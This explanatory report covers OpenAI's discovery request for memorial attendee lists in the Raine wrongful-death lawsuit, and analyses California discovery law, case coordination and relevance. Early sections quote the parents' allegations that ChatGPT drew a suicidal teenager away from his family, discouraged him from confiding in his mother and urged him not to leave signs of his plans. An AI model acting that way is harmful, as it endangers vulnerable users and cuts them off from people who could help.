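# OpenAI's request for the memorial attendee list in the Adam Raine lawsuit

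## What is the Raine lawsuit, and how does discovery work?

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a wrongful-death lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it on 26 August 2025 against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old high school student in California, had died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has since denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Within weeks of the filing, the company's lawyers asked the parents for records of Adam's memorial services, including lists of who attended. They made the request in discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can require information and documents from the other.

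### The parties and the claims

The law firm Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, brought the case for the parents. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025) lists three OpenAI companies and Altman as defendants. It also lists ten employees and ten investors under placeholder names, which the parents intend to replace once they learn who these people are.

Adam's parents make seven claims. Four concern ChatGPT as a product. The parents argue both strict product liability and negligence over its design, and both again over missing warnings. Strict product liability holds a maker responsible for a defective product even if it was careful, while negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The fifth claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law. The sixth, for wrongful death, covers the parents' own losses, including Adam's companionship, his moral support and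 funeral costs. The seventh, a survival action, lets them pursue the claims Adam could have brought had he lived. Besides money, the parents want a court order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, automatically end conversations about self-harm methods and alert parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

The allegation most relevant to the memorial request is that ChatGPT isolated Adam. According to his parents, he began using it for homework in September 2024, came to treat it as his closest confidant, and received replies that pulled him away from family and friends. Their lawyers quote the chats. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". In March 2025, after a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening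 up to her. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it urged him not to leave one. He also wrote that only ChatGPT knew of his earlier attempts.

One side's lawyers picked these excerpts from thousands of chats. In the same filing, Adam writes that he lived for his family, and the talk with his mother did take place, so he does not appear to have withdrawn completely. But the allegation concerns his relations with particular people, and a list of those who came to mourn him would include some of them.

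Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the October 2025 revision of the parents' claims, alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Fortune (2025) reported the three main totals the day after the original filing, so the lawyers had them before discovery could have produced them. The lawyers attribute the confidence scores to OpenAI's own monitoring but don't explain how they obtained them.

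The Raine case is now part of a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge handles related California cases together. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it with similar suits, including *Lacey*, *Enneking* and *Irwin*, under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431.

### What changed in October 2025

The amended complaint is dated 22 October 2025, and by then Edelson PC's lawyers were the only ones on the title page. It has the same seven claims and adds an account of how OpenAI had changed its rules on self-harm.

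They start with guidelines from 2022, which required ChatGPT to refuse such requests with a line like "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before launching its GPT-4o model, OpenAI replaced these with the Model Spec, its published rulebook for how its models should behave. ChatGPT was now to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from the rulebook's list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations, with an instruction to try to prevent imminent harm.

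The family's side summarised this for the press in an unsigned *News Alert* (2025), which goes further than the complaint. According to the alert, the February revision reduced the ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care. But the lawyers concede in the complaint that the February text still read "must not encourage or enable self-harm". There they accuse OpenAI of knowing that the safeguard didn't work, rather than of removing it.

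The figures on Adam's use need the same check, because the most striking ones come from the press sheet.

| 2025 | Edelson PC, amended complaint | *News Alert* |
|---|---|---|
| January | A few dozen chats a day | A few dozen chats a day, 1.6% with self-harm language |
| March | Nearly four hours of use a day | 200 chats a day, 11% with self-harm language |
| April | More than 300 chats a day; a "tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language" since January | 300 chats a day, 17% with self-harm language |

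The percentages don't appear in the complaint, but they explain its "tenfold", since 17% is a little over ten times 1.6%. However, that is a rise in the share of messages, and the complaint's wording suggests a rise in the number of messages. If "a few dozen" means about 36 chats a day, the number would have grown nearly ninetyfold.

Seventeen percent of 300 daily chats is about 50 a day, or some 350 a week. But elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers say OpenAI's systems flagged just over 20 messages a week in April, and 377 in the whole period from September. "Self-harm language" must therefore be a much looser category than the flags, and neither document defines it. A steep rise between January and April is plausible on either measure, but the exact percentages should carry little weight until someone explains how the family's side counted.

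The timing does not show what caused the rise either. The lawyers link it to the February revision, but they also say ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with Adam in January, so the revision could at most have made an existing problem worse.

According to TIME (2025), Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, and his colleagues say the new material shifts the case from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct", which could raise the damages. Edelson told the magazine that OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". TIME added that, to succeed, the lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That is close to the "conscious disregard" alleged in the complaint, on which the parents base their demand for punitive damages. Proving it requires evidence of what people inside the company knew, and OpenAI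 holds most of that evidence.

### How discovery works in California

One of the main purposes of discovery is to get evidence the other side holds. California Courts' *Respond to a request for discovery in a court case*, a guide for people handling their own lawsuits, also mentions learning what the other side plans to say and finding "facts or witnesses". The scope is wide, and under the rule in FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*, a party can ask for "the identity and location of persons having knowledge of any discoverable matter". A defendant's request for names is therefore not unusual in itself, although every request must be relevant to the issues in the case.

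OpenAI used a request for production, a written demand that the other side hand over documents, recordings or other items. The requesting side's lawyers write a numbered list of the documents or categories of documents they want and send it to the other side. California Courts' *Use Request for Production* explains that they do not file it with the court. No judge has reviewed the request when it arrives, and the public cannot look it up in a court file. Outsiders usually learn of a request when someone shows it to a reporter or the two sides argue about it in court.

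OpenAI also didn't have to wait to request documents. Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 2031.020* lets a defendant send a request for production at any time without the court's permission. A plaintiff must wait until ten days after serving the summons on the defendant, or after the defendant's first appearance in the case. Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Discovery: Request for Production of Documents and Things* says there is no cap on the number of requests in lawsuits over more than $35,000. An early request or a long list of requests is therefore normal under the rules, whatever one thinks of a particular item.

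The party that receives a request has 30 days to answer in writing, or 35 if it came by mail within California. Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Discovery: Responding to Requests for Production or Inspection* sets out the choices, which the party makes separately for each item:

- It can agree to produce what the other side wants.
- It can state that it is unable to, because the item never existed or is no longer in its possession. It must first make a diligent search.
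- It can make an objection, which is a written refusal on legal grounds to answer all or part of the request.

A family that kept no guest book at a memorial, for example, could answer that no attendance list ever existed. The other side might then ask for the names directly through interrogatories, which are written questions.

Parties commonly object that a request is too broad or burdensome, too vague to answer, or not reasonably calculated to lead to admissible evidence. A party that objects to part of a request must still produce the rest. The party must also swear to its response under penalty of perjury, unless the response contains only objections.

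If the parents object, OpenAI's lawyers must meet and confer with the parents' lawyers before going to the judge. Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* quotes the requirement as a "reasonable and good faith attempt at an informal resolution". The lawyers often do this by exchanging letters, and often one side narrows its request or the other drops part of its objection.

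If the talks fail, the asking side can file a motion to compel, a request that the judge order the other party to answer. This is normally when a judge first sees the dispute. The asking side must give "specific facts showing good cause" for wanting the material, according to the statute quoted in a ruling on Trellis, and attach a declaration that the lawyers tried to settle the matter. Under the version of the code on CounselStack, it must give notice of the motion within 45 days of the verified response or lose the right to compel a further response, unless the two sides have agreed in writing on a later date.

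A party that receives a discovery request can also ask the judge for a protective order, which forbids or limits discovery or restricts how the other side may use the material. Lawyers who have to show a judge something private can ask to file it under seal, which keeps it from the public. A judge can also impose a stay, which pauses all or part of the case.

This process can take months. In a case before the Santa Barbara Superior Court, Sipiora sent the opposing party, Pacifica, a second set of requests on 23 July 2024. Pacifica responded on 30 August. The lawyers failed to settle their differences, and Sipiora filed his motion on 11 October, 42 days after the response and 80 days after the request. He never filed a motion over the first set.

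Many requests end the way that first set did, with one side objecting, the other letting the matter drop, and no judge ruling. The lack of a ruling is therefore poor evidence of whether a request was proper.

### Why the parents got a request and their friends could get subpoenas

As plaintiffs, Matthew and Maria Raine are parties to the case, and a request for production is the ordinary way to get documents from a party. A subpoena, which is a compulsory demand for documents or testimony, is for people who are not part of the case, according to California Courts' *Subpoena someone or something*. With a narrow exception, it takes a deposition subpoena to oblige a non-party to give discovery, under the rule in Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 2020.010*. A deposition subpoena can require someone to answer a lawyer's questions under oath, in person or in writing, or to hand over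 business records.

Adam's friends, teachers and more distant relatives are not parties to the lawsuit. If OpenAI wanted their testimony, it would need to subpoena each of them, and an attendance list would supply the names it needs to do so.

The courts' own guide describes a subpoena form that the court clerk signs, but under Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 2020.210*, a party's lawyer may sign and issue a deposition subpoena without going to the clerk. If nobody objected, OpenAI's lawyers could therefore use the guest list to subpoena a former classmate without a judge reviewing the list or the subpoena.

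The classmate would have some protection. Bona Law's *How to Challenge or Quash a Third-Party Subpoena in California* describes the options for a non-party. They can serve objections to a demand for documents, and the side that wants the documents then has to file a motion to compel. They can also ask the judge for a protective order, or file a motion to quash, which asks the judge to cancel the subpoena. A motion to quash typically requires a declaration that they first tried to resolve the matter informally, so someone whose only connection to the lawsuit was attending a memorial would probably need a lawyer.

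## What did OpenAI ask for, and what became of the request?

Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, received OpenAI's discovery requests on 12 September 2025, 17 days after the parents sued. Watwe (2025) reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* that, on the day of the suit, OpenAI published a blog post about its plans to improve ChatGPT's safeguards, including easier access to emergency services.

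OpenAI's lawyers made the requests almost six weeks before the amended complaint, so they were working from the original, in which the parents already alleged that ChatGPT had drawn Adam away from his family and friends. The lawyers can't have been reacting to the amended complaint's more serious allegation, that OpenAI weakened its safeguards on purpose, unless they knew it was coming.

### What OpenAI's lawyers asked for

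Press reports identify these items:

- documents relating to memorial services or events in Adam's honour
- videos and photographs taken at them
- eulogies
- invitation lists, attendance lists and guestbooks
- information about therapy
- the names of anyone who had cared for or supervised Adam over five years, including teachers, coaches and bus drivers

The memorial items appear to come from a single request, which the Financial Times quoted from a document it had reviewed. Dupré's *OpenAI Makes Bizarre Demand of Family Whose Son Was Allegedly Killed* repeats most of the wording. The request begins with "all documents relating to memorial services or events", followed by "including but not limited to" and the examples of recordings, eulogies and lists. Read literally, the request would also cover a printed order of service or the parents' emails to relatives about the arrangements.

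The published wording of the request is incomplete. techyes' *OpenAI’s latest legal request is raising eyebrows* reproduces the newspaper's quotation with an ellipsis between the eulogies and the invitation lists. Dupré breaks the quotation at the same point and inserts her own words, so her readers can't tell that anything is missing. The omitted words may be unimportant, but they could also contain further items or a limit on the request, so its exact scope is uncertain.

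In the wording that the Financial Times published, OpenAI's lawyers asked for any invitation list, attendance list or guestbook. That covers only lists that already existed, so Adam's parents would not have had to write one. Some coverage described the request less precisely, including a report quoted by Above the Law (2025) that OpenAI wanted "a complete list of attendees". The difference may be small in practice, since anyone with the guestbook, the photographs and the videos could identify many of the mourners.

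Dupré and Above the Law also refer to a funeral, but the request's wording, "memorial services or events", is broader. It would presumably cover a funeral, a vigil at Adam's school or a gathering months later.

The last two items on the list come from The Atlantic, which reviewed the discovery documents in November 2025. The five-year period starts when Adam was about 11, and he began using ChatGPT only in September 2024, so most of it came before he had used ChatGPT. OpenAI may have asked for these names in interrogatories, separately from its request for documents. Some of Adam's teachers and coaches probably attended a memorial, in which case OpenAI would have received their names through either request.

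### How the request became public

The Financial Times reported the request on about 22 October 2025, some 40 days after Edelson received it. The parents filed their amended complaint at the same time, so readers learned of the memorial request and the new allegations together. The family's *News Alert* describes the filing as something the parents "will" do on 22 October, so their side had prepared material for the press in advance. That makes it plausible that the family's lawyers also gave the newspaper the discovery document, although Dupré does not identify its source.

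This has caused some confusion about Edelson's remark to the Financial Times that "this goes from a case about recklessness to willfulness", which Dupré quotes directly after her account of the memorial request. He was almost certainly talking about the amended complaint, because the family's side described the new allegations to other journalists in nearly the same terms. The family's lawyers called the request itself "unusual" and "intentional harassment".

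According to Dupré, the lawyers also hinted that OpenAI might subpoena more or less everyone in Adam's life. The published part of the request does not mention subpoenas, and Dupré does not report that anyone who attended a memorial had received one. Their prediction is reasonable, but a lawyer can also collect names and then contact only a few people, or nobody.

OpenAI did not immediately answer Dupré's questions about the request, and she wrote that its reasons were unclear. On 25 November the company published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which does not mention the memorial services. In an update on 17 December, OpenAI promised to keep to its principles, including "only seeking information that's relevant to the case", but neither defended nor withdrew the memorial request.

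### The parents' response and the deadlines

To refuse the request, the parents had to object in writing, since calling it harassment in a newspaper has no legal effect. Their lawyers' comments to the press do not show which items the parents supplied and which they refused. The parents could, for example, have handed over information about Adam's therapy while objecting to the request for the guestbooks.

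Parties ordinarily have 30 days to answer such a request. The parents received theirs on 12 September, so their response would have been due in mid-October, about a week before the story appeared. Lawyers often agree to extend this deadline, so the response may have come later.

If the parents gave a verified response on time, OpenAI's 45 days to file a motion to compel would have run out at about the end of November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit on 25 November, but there is no sign of a motion over the memorial material. Either the two sides agreed in writing to a later deadline, or they settled the matter between themselves, or OpenAI let its right to compel a further response lapse. Even if that right lapsed, its lawyers could still have asked Matthew and Maria Raine about the memorial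 services in a deposition.

### The fight over coordination

By then other families had sued OpenAI. On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more lawsuits in Los Angeles and San Francisco, one of them with the Lanier Law Firm. Eight days later they petitioned for one judge to handle those seven and the Raine case together. Their petition is attached to the Superior Court of California's coordination order.

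The petitioners argued that the eight cases had the same defendants and concerned the same version of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI would probably raise the same defences in all of them. Separate judges would have to rule on the same motions and might disagree, and lawyers would have to question the same OpenAI employees several times. The petitioners estimated that preparing the eight cases for trial would require deposing at least 20 corporate staff, 15 experts and 25 lay witnesses. The last figure is about three lay witnesses per case, far fewer than the number of people at most memorials, but OpenAI's lawyers may have wanted to question more than the plaintiffs estimated.

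California judges must also consider how far each case has progressed, because coordination is more disruptive when one case is well ahead of the others. The petitioners wrote, "Discovery has not begun in any of these cases." That conflicts with the request Edelson had received two months earlier. The petitioners may have meant that nobody had yet exchanged documents or taken depositions. They may also have been careless, since the petition elsewhere wrongly dates the Raine lawsuit to 2026 and gives two different ages for another of the people who died. They also had an interest in presenting all eight cases as equally new.

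The Tech Justice Law Project had left the Raine case by then and may not have followed discovery. Either way, the petition is weak evidence that OpenAI never made the request, since the Financial Times had quoted from the document itself three weeks earlier.

According to *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026), the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, assigned a judge in December to decide on the petition. The judge, Stephen M. Murphy, held a hearing on 30 January 2026. OpenAI and Altman had filed a brief in favour of coordination. The Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it.

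Murphy did not record the Raines' reasons in his order, but a delay would have hurt them most. Their case was ten weeks older than the seven filed in November. They had already amended their complaint and had at least one set of discovery requests to answer, while some of the other plaintiffs had only just sued. OpenAI had already filed its own motion for a stay, with a hearing set for 19 February.

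### The order of 3 February 2026

Murphy granted the petition and recommended San Francisco for the joint proceeding. Coordinated cases can still go to trial separately, a point for which the petitioners cited *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court*, a 1992 California appeal over breast implants. The Raines could therefore have their own trial, with evidence about Adam's life that has no bearing on the other families' cases.

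Reports differ on how many cases Murphy coordinated. His order lists 12, as do MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives 13, but it appeared the day before the written order. The extra case is probably *Knowlton*, which was on a list the petitioners emailed to the court. Murphy left it out because he had no evidence that the lawyers had given proper notice. In March, Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the Judicial Council had agreed to an initial ten, which is harder to explain. The order is the best authority for what Murphy decided, and it includes *Raine*.

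Murphy's order stayed all 12 cases until the Judicial Council assigned a trial judge, and barred the filing of any discovery motion in the meantime. During the stay, OpenAI could not ask a judge to order the parents to hand over the guestbooks if they had refused. The parents could not seek a protective order against the request, or compel OpenAI to produce its internal records.

OpenAI's own motion for a stay was now unnecessary, and Murphy took it off the calendar.

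Murphy still required the two sides' lawyers to meet and confer in good faith about any "outstanding issues concerning the sufficiency of discovery responses". If the memorial request was in dispute, Edelson and OpenAI's lawyers had to keep discussing it. But the duty applied only "to the extent the parties have engaged in discovery", and Murphy did not name a case or a request. He may have had *Raine* in mind as the oldest of the 12 cases, or he may have been allowing for disputes he didn't know about. The order therefore doesn't show whether the memorial request was still open in February.

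### The case under Judge Schulman

The Judicial Council approved the coordination. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* confirms that the joint proceeding was based in San Francisco and also included cases from Los Angeles, Alameda and San Diego counties. By the summer the cases were before Judge Ethan P. Schulman. Murphy's ban on discovery motions was to last only until a trial judge took over, so OpenAI could then have raised the memorial request with Schulman, unless he imposed his own pause.

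The proceeding had grown a great deal by the hearing on Friday 24 July, which Swift (2026) covered in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Lawyers for the plaintiffs said the number of lawsuits, then about two dozen, could soon reach 50 or more. Microsoft was now a defendant too, although the Raines had not sued it in either version of their complaint. Swift expected the litigation to take years.

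In early August Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs. It consists of four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In large coordinated cases, such lawyers usually run the work that all the plaintiffs share, such as requesting the defendant's internal documents. Schulman told them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they did not. The plaintiffs' lawyers had proposed the arrangement jointly, so the split over coordination in January had evidently not stopped them from agreeing on how to run the cases.

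A leadership team has less to do with a request about one family's memorial services, because the parents hold that material and their own lawyers would ordinarily handle the request. But if Schulman ever ruled on it, his decision would matter to the other bereaved families in the proceeding, because OpenAI could ask each of them for the same kind of material.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints filed against the company on 13 and 14 October. State attorneys general filed eight of them in their own states' courts. The Tech Justice Law Project and its partners filed four in San Francisco and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding.

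As of December 2026, the public record does not show whether the court ruled on the memorial request, OpenAI withdrew it, or the parents handed over the material. The lawyers could have settled the matter by letter at any point since September 2025 without telling the court, or the request could still be unanswered.

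## Was there a legitimate legal reason to ask?

OpenAI has not publicly explained why its lawyers wanted the memorial records. Its general statement of 25 November 2025 on mental health litigation comes closest, promising to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect". On 17 December it added a promise to seek only relevant information, but this commits it to very little, because the rules already require that and California judges interpret relevance broadly. OpenAI's defence is a better guide to what its lawyers might have wanted from the people who attended the memorial.

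### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer, a defendant's formal reply to a complaint, on the day it published the statement. According to Bloomberg Law, its lawyers wrote that a full reading of Adam's chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. They said he had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

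MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes another sentence that bears more directly on the mourners. In it, OpenAI's lawyers say that Adam told ChatGPT in his last days and weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, "including trusted persons in his life", and that they had ignored him.

Anyone Adam reached out to would be an important witness, and some of them were probably at a memorial for him. They might confirm that he came to them, which would count against the allegation that ChatGPT had cut him off from everyone. Or they might deny it, or say that he dropped hints they didn't understand. Such hints would fit with his parents' account that he wrote that only ChatGPT knew of his earlier attempts.

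OpenAI filed this answer 74 days after Edelson received the memorial request, so it doesn't prove what its lawyers were thinking in September. But OpenAI had Adam's chats all along, and its lawyers may already have read them.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes another of OpenAI's defences, that Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT at least contributed to the harm. The evidence for this defence is in the chats and OpenAI's terms of use, and the mourners could add little to it.

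Edelson called OpenAI's answer "disturbing" and said that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam. The answer does point to the people around Adam, but a defendant that denies causing a death usually points to other causes and needs evidence to do so.

The two sides also disagreed about how much of the chats the public should see. OpenAI said the parents had quoted the chats selectively. It submitted the transcripts under seal and said it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly. According to OpenAI, the parents had chosen by 17 December to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. The company said it would follow the court's decision.

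The memorial guestbooks and recordings include information about people who have not sued anyone. Adam's parents can't give up those people's privacy for them, so their willingness to publish Adam's chats doesn't remove the privacy objection to OpenAI's request. Sealing the records wouldn't remove it either, because OpenAI's lawyers would still have them.

### What California law allows

The California Legislature's *SB 1574* (2012) contains the tests for relevance and burden. Under section 2017.010 of the Code of Civil Procedure, information must be relevant to the subject of the case and either be admissible or appear "reasonably calculated to lead to the discovery of admissible evidence". A guestbook can therefore qualify even if it is inadmissible, provided it could lead to a useful witness.

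The main limit is section 2017.020, which requires a judge to restrict discovery if its "burden, expense, or intrusiveness" clearly outweighs the likelihood that it will lead to admissible evidence. The word "clearly" favours the side seeking discovery. But a party "or other affected person" can ask for protection, so a friend who had signed the guestbook could go to the judge without waiting for a subpoena. The friend would risk a penalty, which the losing side must pay unless it had substantial justification or the penalty would be unjust.

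Section 2031.060 of California's *Code of Civil Procedure* covers protective orders against requests for production. The judge must limit a request for electronic material if it is unreasonably duplicative or if the information is available from a source that is "more convenient, less burdensome, or less expensive". Section 2019.030 sets a similar limit on discovery in general. A phone video of a memorial would come under the rule for electronic material, and a paper guestbook under the general one.

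The Supreme Court of California has interpreted the right to discovery broadly. *Michael Williams v. Marshalls of CA LLC* (2017), usually cited as *Williams v. Superior Court*, concerned a shop worker who sued his employer over missed breaks and unpaid wages. He asked for the names and contact details of about 16,500 employees across the state. The trial judge limited him to employees at the store where he worked, and required him to be deposed for at least six hours before he could ask again for the rest.

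The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It treated the names of potential witnesses as a routine part of discovery, told judges to resolve doubts about relevance in favour of disclosure, and held that Williams did not have to prove his case first. It acknowledged that a broad right to discovery allows some fishing expeditions and said the legislature had granted the right anyway.

OpenAI's lawyers could cite all of this, but their position is weaker than Williams's. He used interrogatories, and a party that refuses to answer an interrogatory has to justify the refusal. OpenAI asked for documents, so it would have to show good cause before a judge ordered the parents to produce them. The Marshalls employees also stood to gain from the lawsuit, and the court doubted that they would want their details kept from someone suing on their behalf. Adam's friends are unlikely to want their details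 given to the company his parents blame for his death.

Privacy is a separate objection. California voters added a right to privacy to the state constitution in 1972. In *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Assn* (1994), student athletes at Stanford challenged drug tests run by the private association that regulates college sport. The athletes lost, but the California Supreme Court held that the right to privacy applies against private organisations as well as the government. OpenAI therefore could not defeat a privacy objection by arguing that it is a private company.

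Under the *Hill* test, as the Supreme Court of California restated it in *Williams*, the person who objects must first show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious intrusion. The judge then weighs these against the reasons for disclosure, considering alternatives and safeguards. The side that wants the information needs a "compelling" reason only if disclosure would obviously invade an interest fundamental to personal autonomy. Marshalls objected on the basis of its employees' privacy, and the court considered the objection, though Marshalls lost. The Raines could presumably object on the basis of the mourners' privacy.

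### What the parents could recover

Relevance also depends on what the parents have to prove to win damages. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3922. Wrongful Death* (2025) is the model jury instruction for parents who have lost a child. It allows damages for the losses the Raines claim, such as companionship and funeral costs, but not for the parents' "grief, sorrow, or mental anguish".

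A recording of a memorial mostly shows grief, so it would add little to the question of damages. But the request was also broad enough to cover receipts for the service, which the parents would need anyway to recover the cost.

Damages for lost companionship also give OpenAI a reason to examine the family's relationships, though this is unpleasant for the parents. Advocate Magazine's *Maximizing non-economic damages in wrongful-death trials* warns plaintiffs' lawyers that the defence will use prejudicial evidence to "diminish the value of the relationship" with the person who died.

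Such evidence could help OpenAI on one issue and hurt it on another. Proof that Adam was close to his parents would weaken the isolation allegation but make the loss of his companionship look greater. Proof that he was distant from them would reduce the damages but support the allegation, unless OpenAI could show that the distance began before he used ChatGPT. The evidence could also both help and hurt the parents, but they can argue that they were close to Adam until ChatGPT came between them.

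The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3919. Survival Damages (Code Civ. Proc., § 377.34)* describes a temporary rule that allows damages in some survival actions to include the dead person's own pain and suffering. If the rule covers the survival action in this case, Adam's state of mind in his last months matters to damages as well as to causation. Friends who saw him then could testify about it.

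### The attendance list and the list of carers

There is no known ruling on the memorial request, so any account of how these rules apply to it is analysis, and the answer depends on the item requested.

The attendance list has the most obvious rationale. Above the Law, a legal news site that strongly criticised the request, accepts that it makes sense to contact people who were close to Adam if the lawsuit depends on ChatGPT having isolated him from his friends and family. But the site doubts that a memorial is the right place to look for them.

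The list would be nearly useless as direct evidence of whether Adam was isolated. Attending the memorial shows that someone cared about Adam or his parents, but not that he was confiding in that person in March. Hundreds of people might attend even if Adam had told none of them how he felt, and a small service might only mean that his parents wanted privacy.

OpenAI also has better evidence that Adam had friends. Four days after the request arrived, his father told a Senate hearing that Adam was known as a prankster among "his many friends", who at first thought the news of his death was another prank (Raine, 2025). OpenAI's lawyers could ask him about those friends in a deposition. The friends' disbelief suggests they didn't know how bad things were. That fits the parents' account, but teenagers hid suicidal thoughts from their friends long before chatbots existed.

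The list would be more useful for finding witnesses, though it would identify them imprecisely. Section 2017.010 covers the identity of people who know something relevant, but a guestbook signature shows only that someone attended. The list might include Maria Raine's colleagues, and it would omit a close friend of Adam's who couldn't face the service.

The mourners have the most at stake, and many of Adam's friends are presumably minors. Still, a list of names is less revealing than medical or financial records, a distinction the court drew in *Williams*. A judge might find the intrusion real but moderate.

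A narrower question would probably have worked better. OpenAI could have used an interrogatory to ask which friends and relatives were in regular contact with Adam between September 2024 and April 2025. That would have covered the months when he was using ChatGPT and left out the parents' acquaintances, and the parents would have had to justify any refusal to answer.

A judge could also require safeguards. In the employment cases discussed in *Williams*, workers received a notice and could opt out of having their details shared. An opt-out would work less well here, because someone who had ignored a plea for help would have a strong reason to use it. An order limiting the use of the names to the lawsuit would be more practical.

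Above the Law suggests Adam's social media as a less intrusive source. His public posts and friend lists would be less intrusive, and they would also show whom he knew while he was alive. But his private messages could reveal far more about him and his friends than a guestbook would.

OpenAI already had another source of names in the chats, where Adam wrote about the people in his life. If he told ChatGPT that particular people had ignored him, OpenAI's lawyers could search the chats for their names and ask his parents to identify anyone the lawyers didn't recognize.

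The five-year list of carers would also name teachers and coaches, who saw Adam week after week and are likely to know more about him than most of the adults in a guestbook. The attendance list would therefore add little for adult witnesses outside the family. But the list of carers would leave out classmates, friends and probably most relatives, who matter most to the isolation allegation. OpenAI would still need names, mainly those of friends and relatives, but the interrogatory would be enough to get them.

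OpenAI's defence on causation explains part of the five-year period, because the company says Adam's suicidal thoughts began several years before he used ChatGPT. A teacher who knew him at 13 might remember whether he seemed troubled, but the same reasoning is much weaker for a bus driver.

The request would intrude fairly little on privacy, since most of these people were adults doing a job. The burden would fall mainly on the parents, who would have to recall everyone who had supervised their son in that time. Under *Williams*, they would need evidence of the work involved to object to that burden. OpenAI could reduce the burden by asking only about adults who had regular contact with Adam or had raised concerns about him, and by getting the names of school staff from the school.

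### The eulogies and the videos

The eulogies could have some value. Families choose speakers who knew the person well, so the speakers' names would be a better guide to witnesses than a guestbook. A speaker might also describe Adam's friendships, plans or troubles. But people speak at a memorial to honour the dead and comfort the living, and they leave things out. A eulogy that described Adam as happy and surrounded by friends would be poor evidence that he was.

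Anything Matthew or Maria Raine said about their son would matter more, because courts generally allow one side to use the other side's own statements against it. If either parent had said that Adam struggled for years before he used ChatGPT, the remark would help OpenAI dispute causation. That is a reason to ask for the parents' eulogies, but not for those by a school friend or sibling, who would not have expected the company's lawyers to read them.

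OpenAI would have a strong claim to any of this material only if the parents planned to use it at trial, for example by playing a recording to the jury to show what they had lost. The company's lawyers would then need to see it beforehand to avoid being surprised. OpenAI could have met that need by requesting only the memorial material the parents intended to use as evidence, which would have left the rest private.

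Without such a plan, the videos and photographs are the hardest items to justify. The eulogies and guestbook already show what was said and who attended, so the recordings would mainly add people's faces and behaviour. People behave unpredictably at memorials, so a relative's manner there would be very weak evidence if a defence lawyer wanted to argue that the family was not close before Adam died. The recordings would also be more intrusive than the other items, since they could show children in distress. A judge could limit this part of the request under section 2017.020 because of its intrusiveness, or under section 2031.060 if less intrusive sources contained the same information.

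### What a judge might have ordered

A judge would probably not have rejected the whole request. In *Williams*, the Supreme Court of California repeated its advice that trial judges should, where possible, limit discovery rather than deny it outright. The judge would most likely have ordered the parents to produce the names of people close to Adam, the funeral receipts and perhaps their own eulogies, and restricted how OpenAI could use them. The videos would probably have stayed with the family unless the parents wanted to use them at trial.

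OpenAI's lawyers may have asked for more than they expected to get. They had a legitimate reason to look for witnesses who knew Adam, but that reason does not justify requesting "all documents" about his memorials.

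## Was the request harassment, and was it part of a pattern?

When the Financial Times reported the request, the family's lawyers called it "unusual" and "intentional harassment". Jay Edelson later called it "despicable" and spoke of bullying. Public reaction was similar. Dupré quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a musician who campaigns for ethical AI training, calling it "absolutely sickening". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, wrote "What on earth." Grady Booch of IBM Research made a sarcastic remark about trusting OpenAI and Sam Altman with the future.

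These short posts express disgust or disbelief without discussing discovery law. Above the Law discusses it and is about as harsh, though it sees some point in looking for people close to Adam. The reactions show how the request looked to outsiders but not why OpenAI's lawyers made it.

### Intent, effect and legality

"Harassment" could mean that OpenAI's lawyers wanted to intimidate the parents, that the request did intimidate them, or that it was an improper use of discovery. Any of these could be true without the others.

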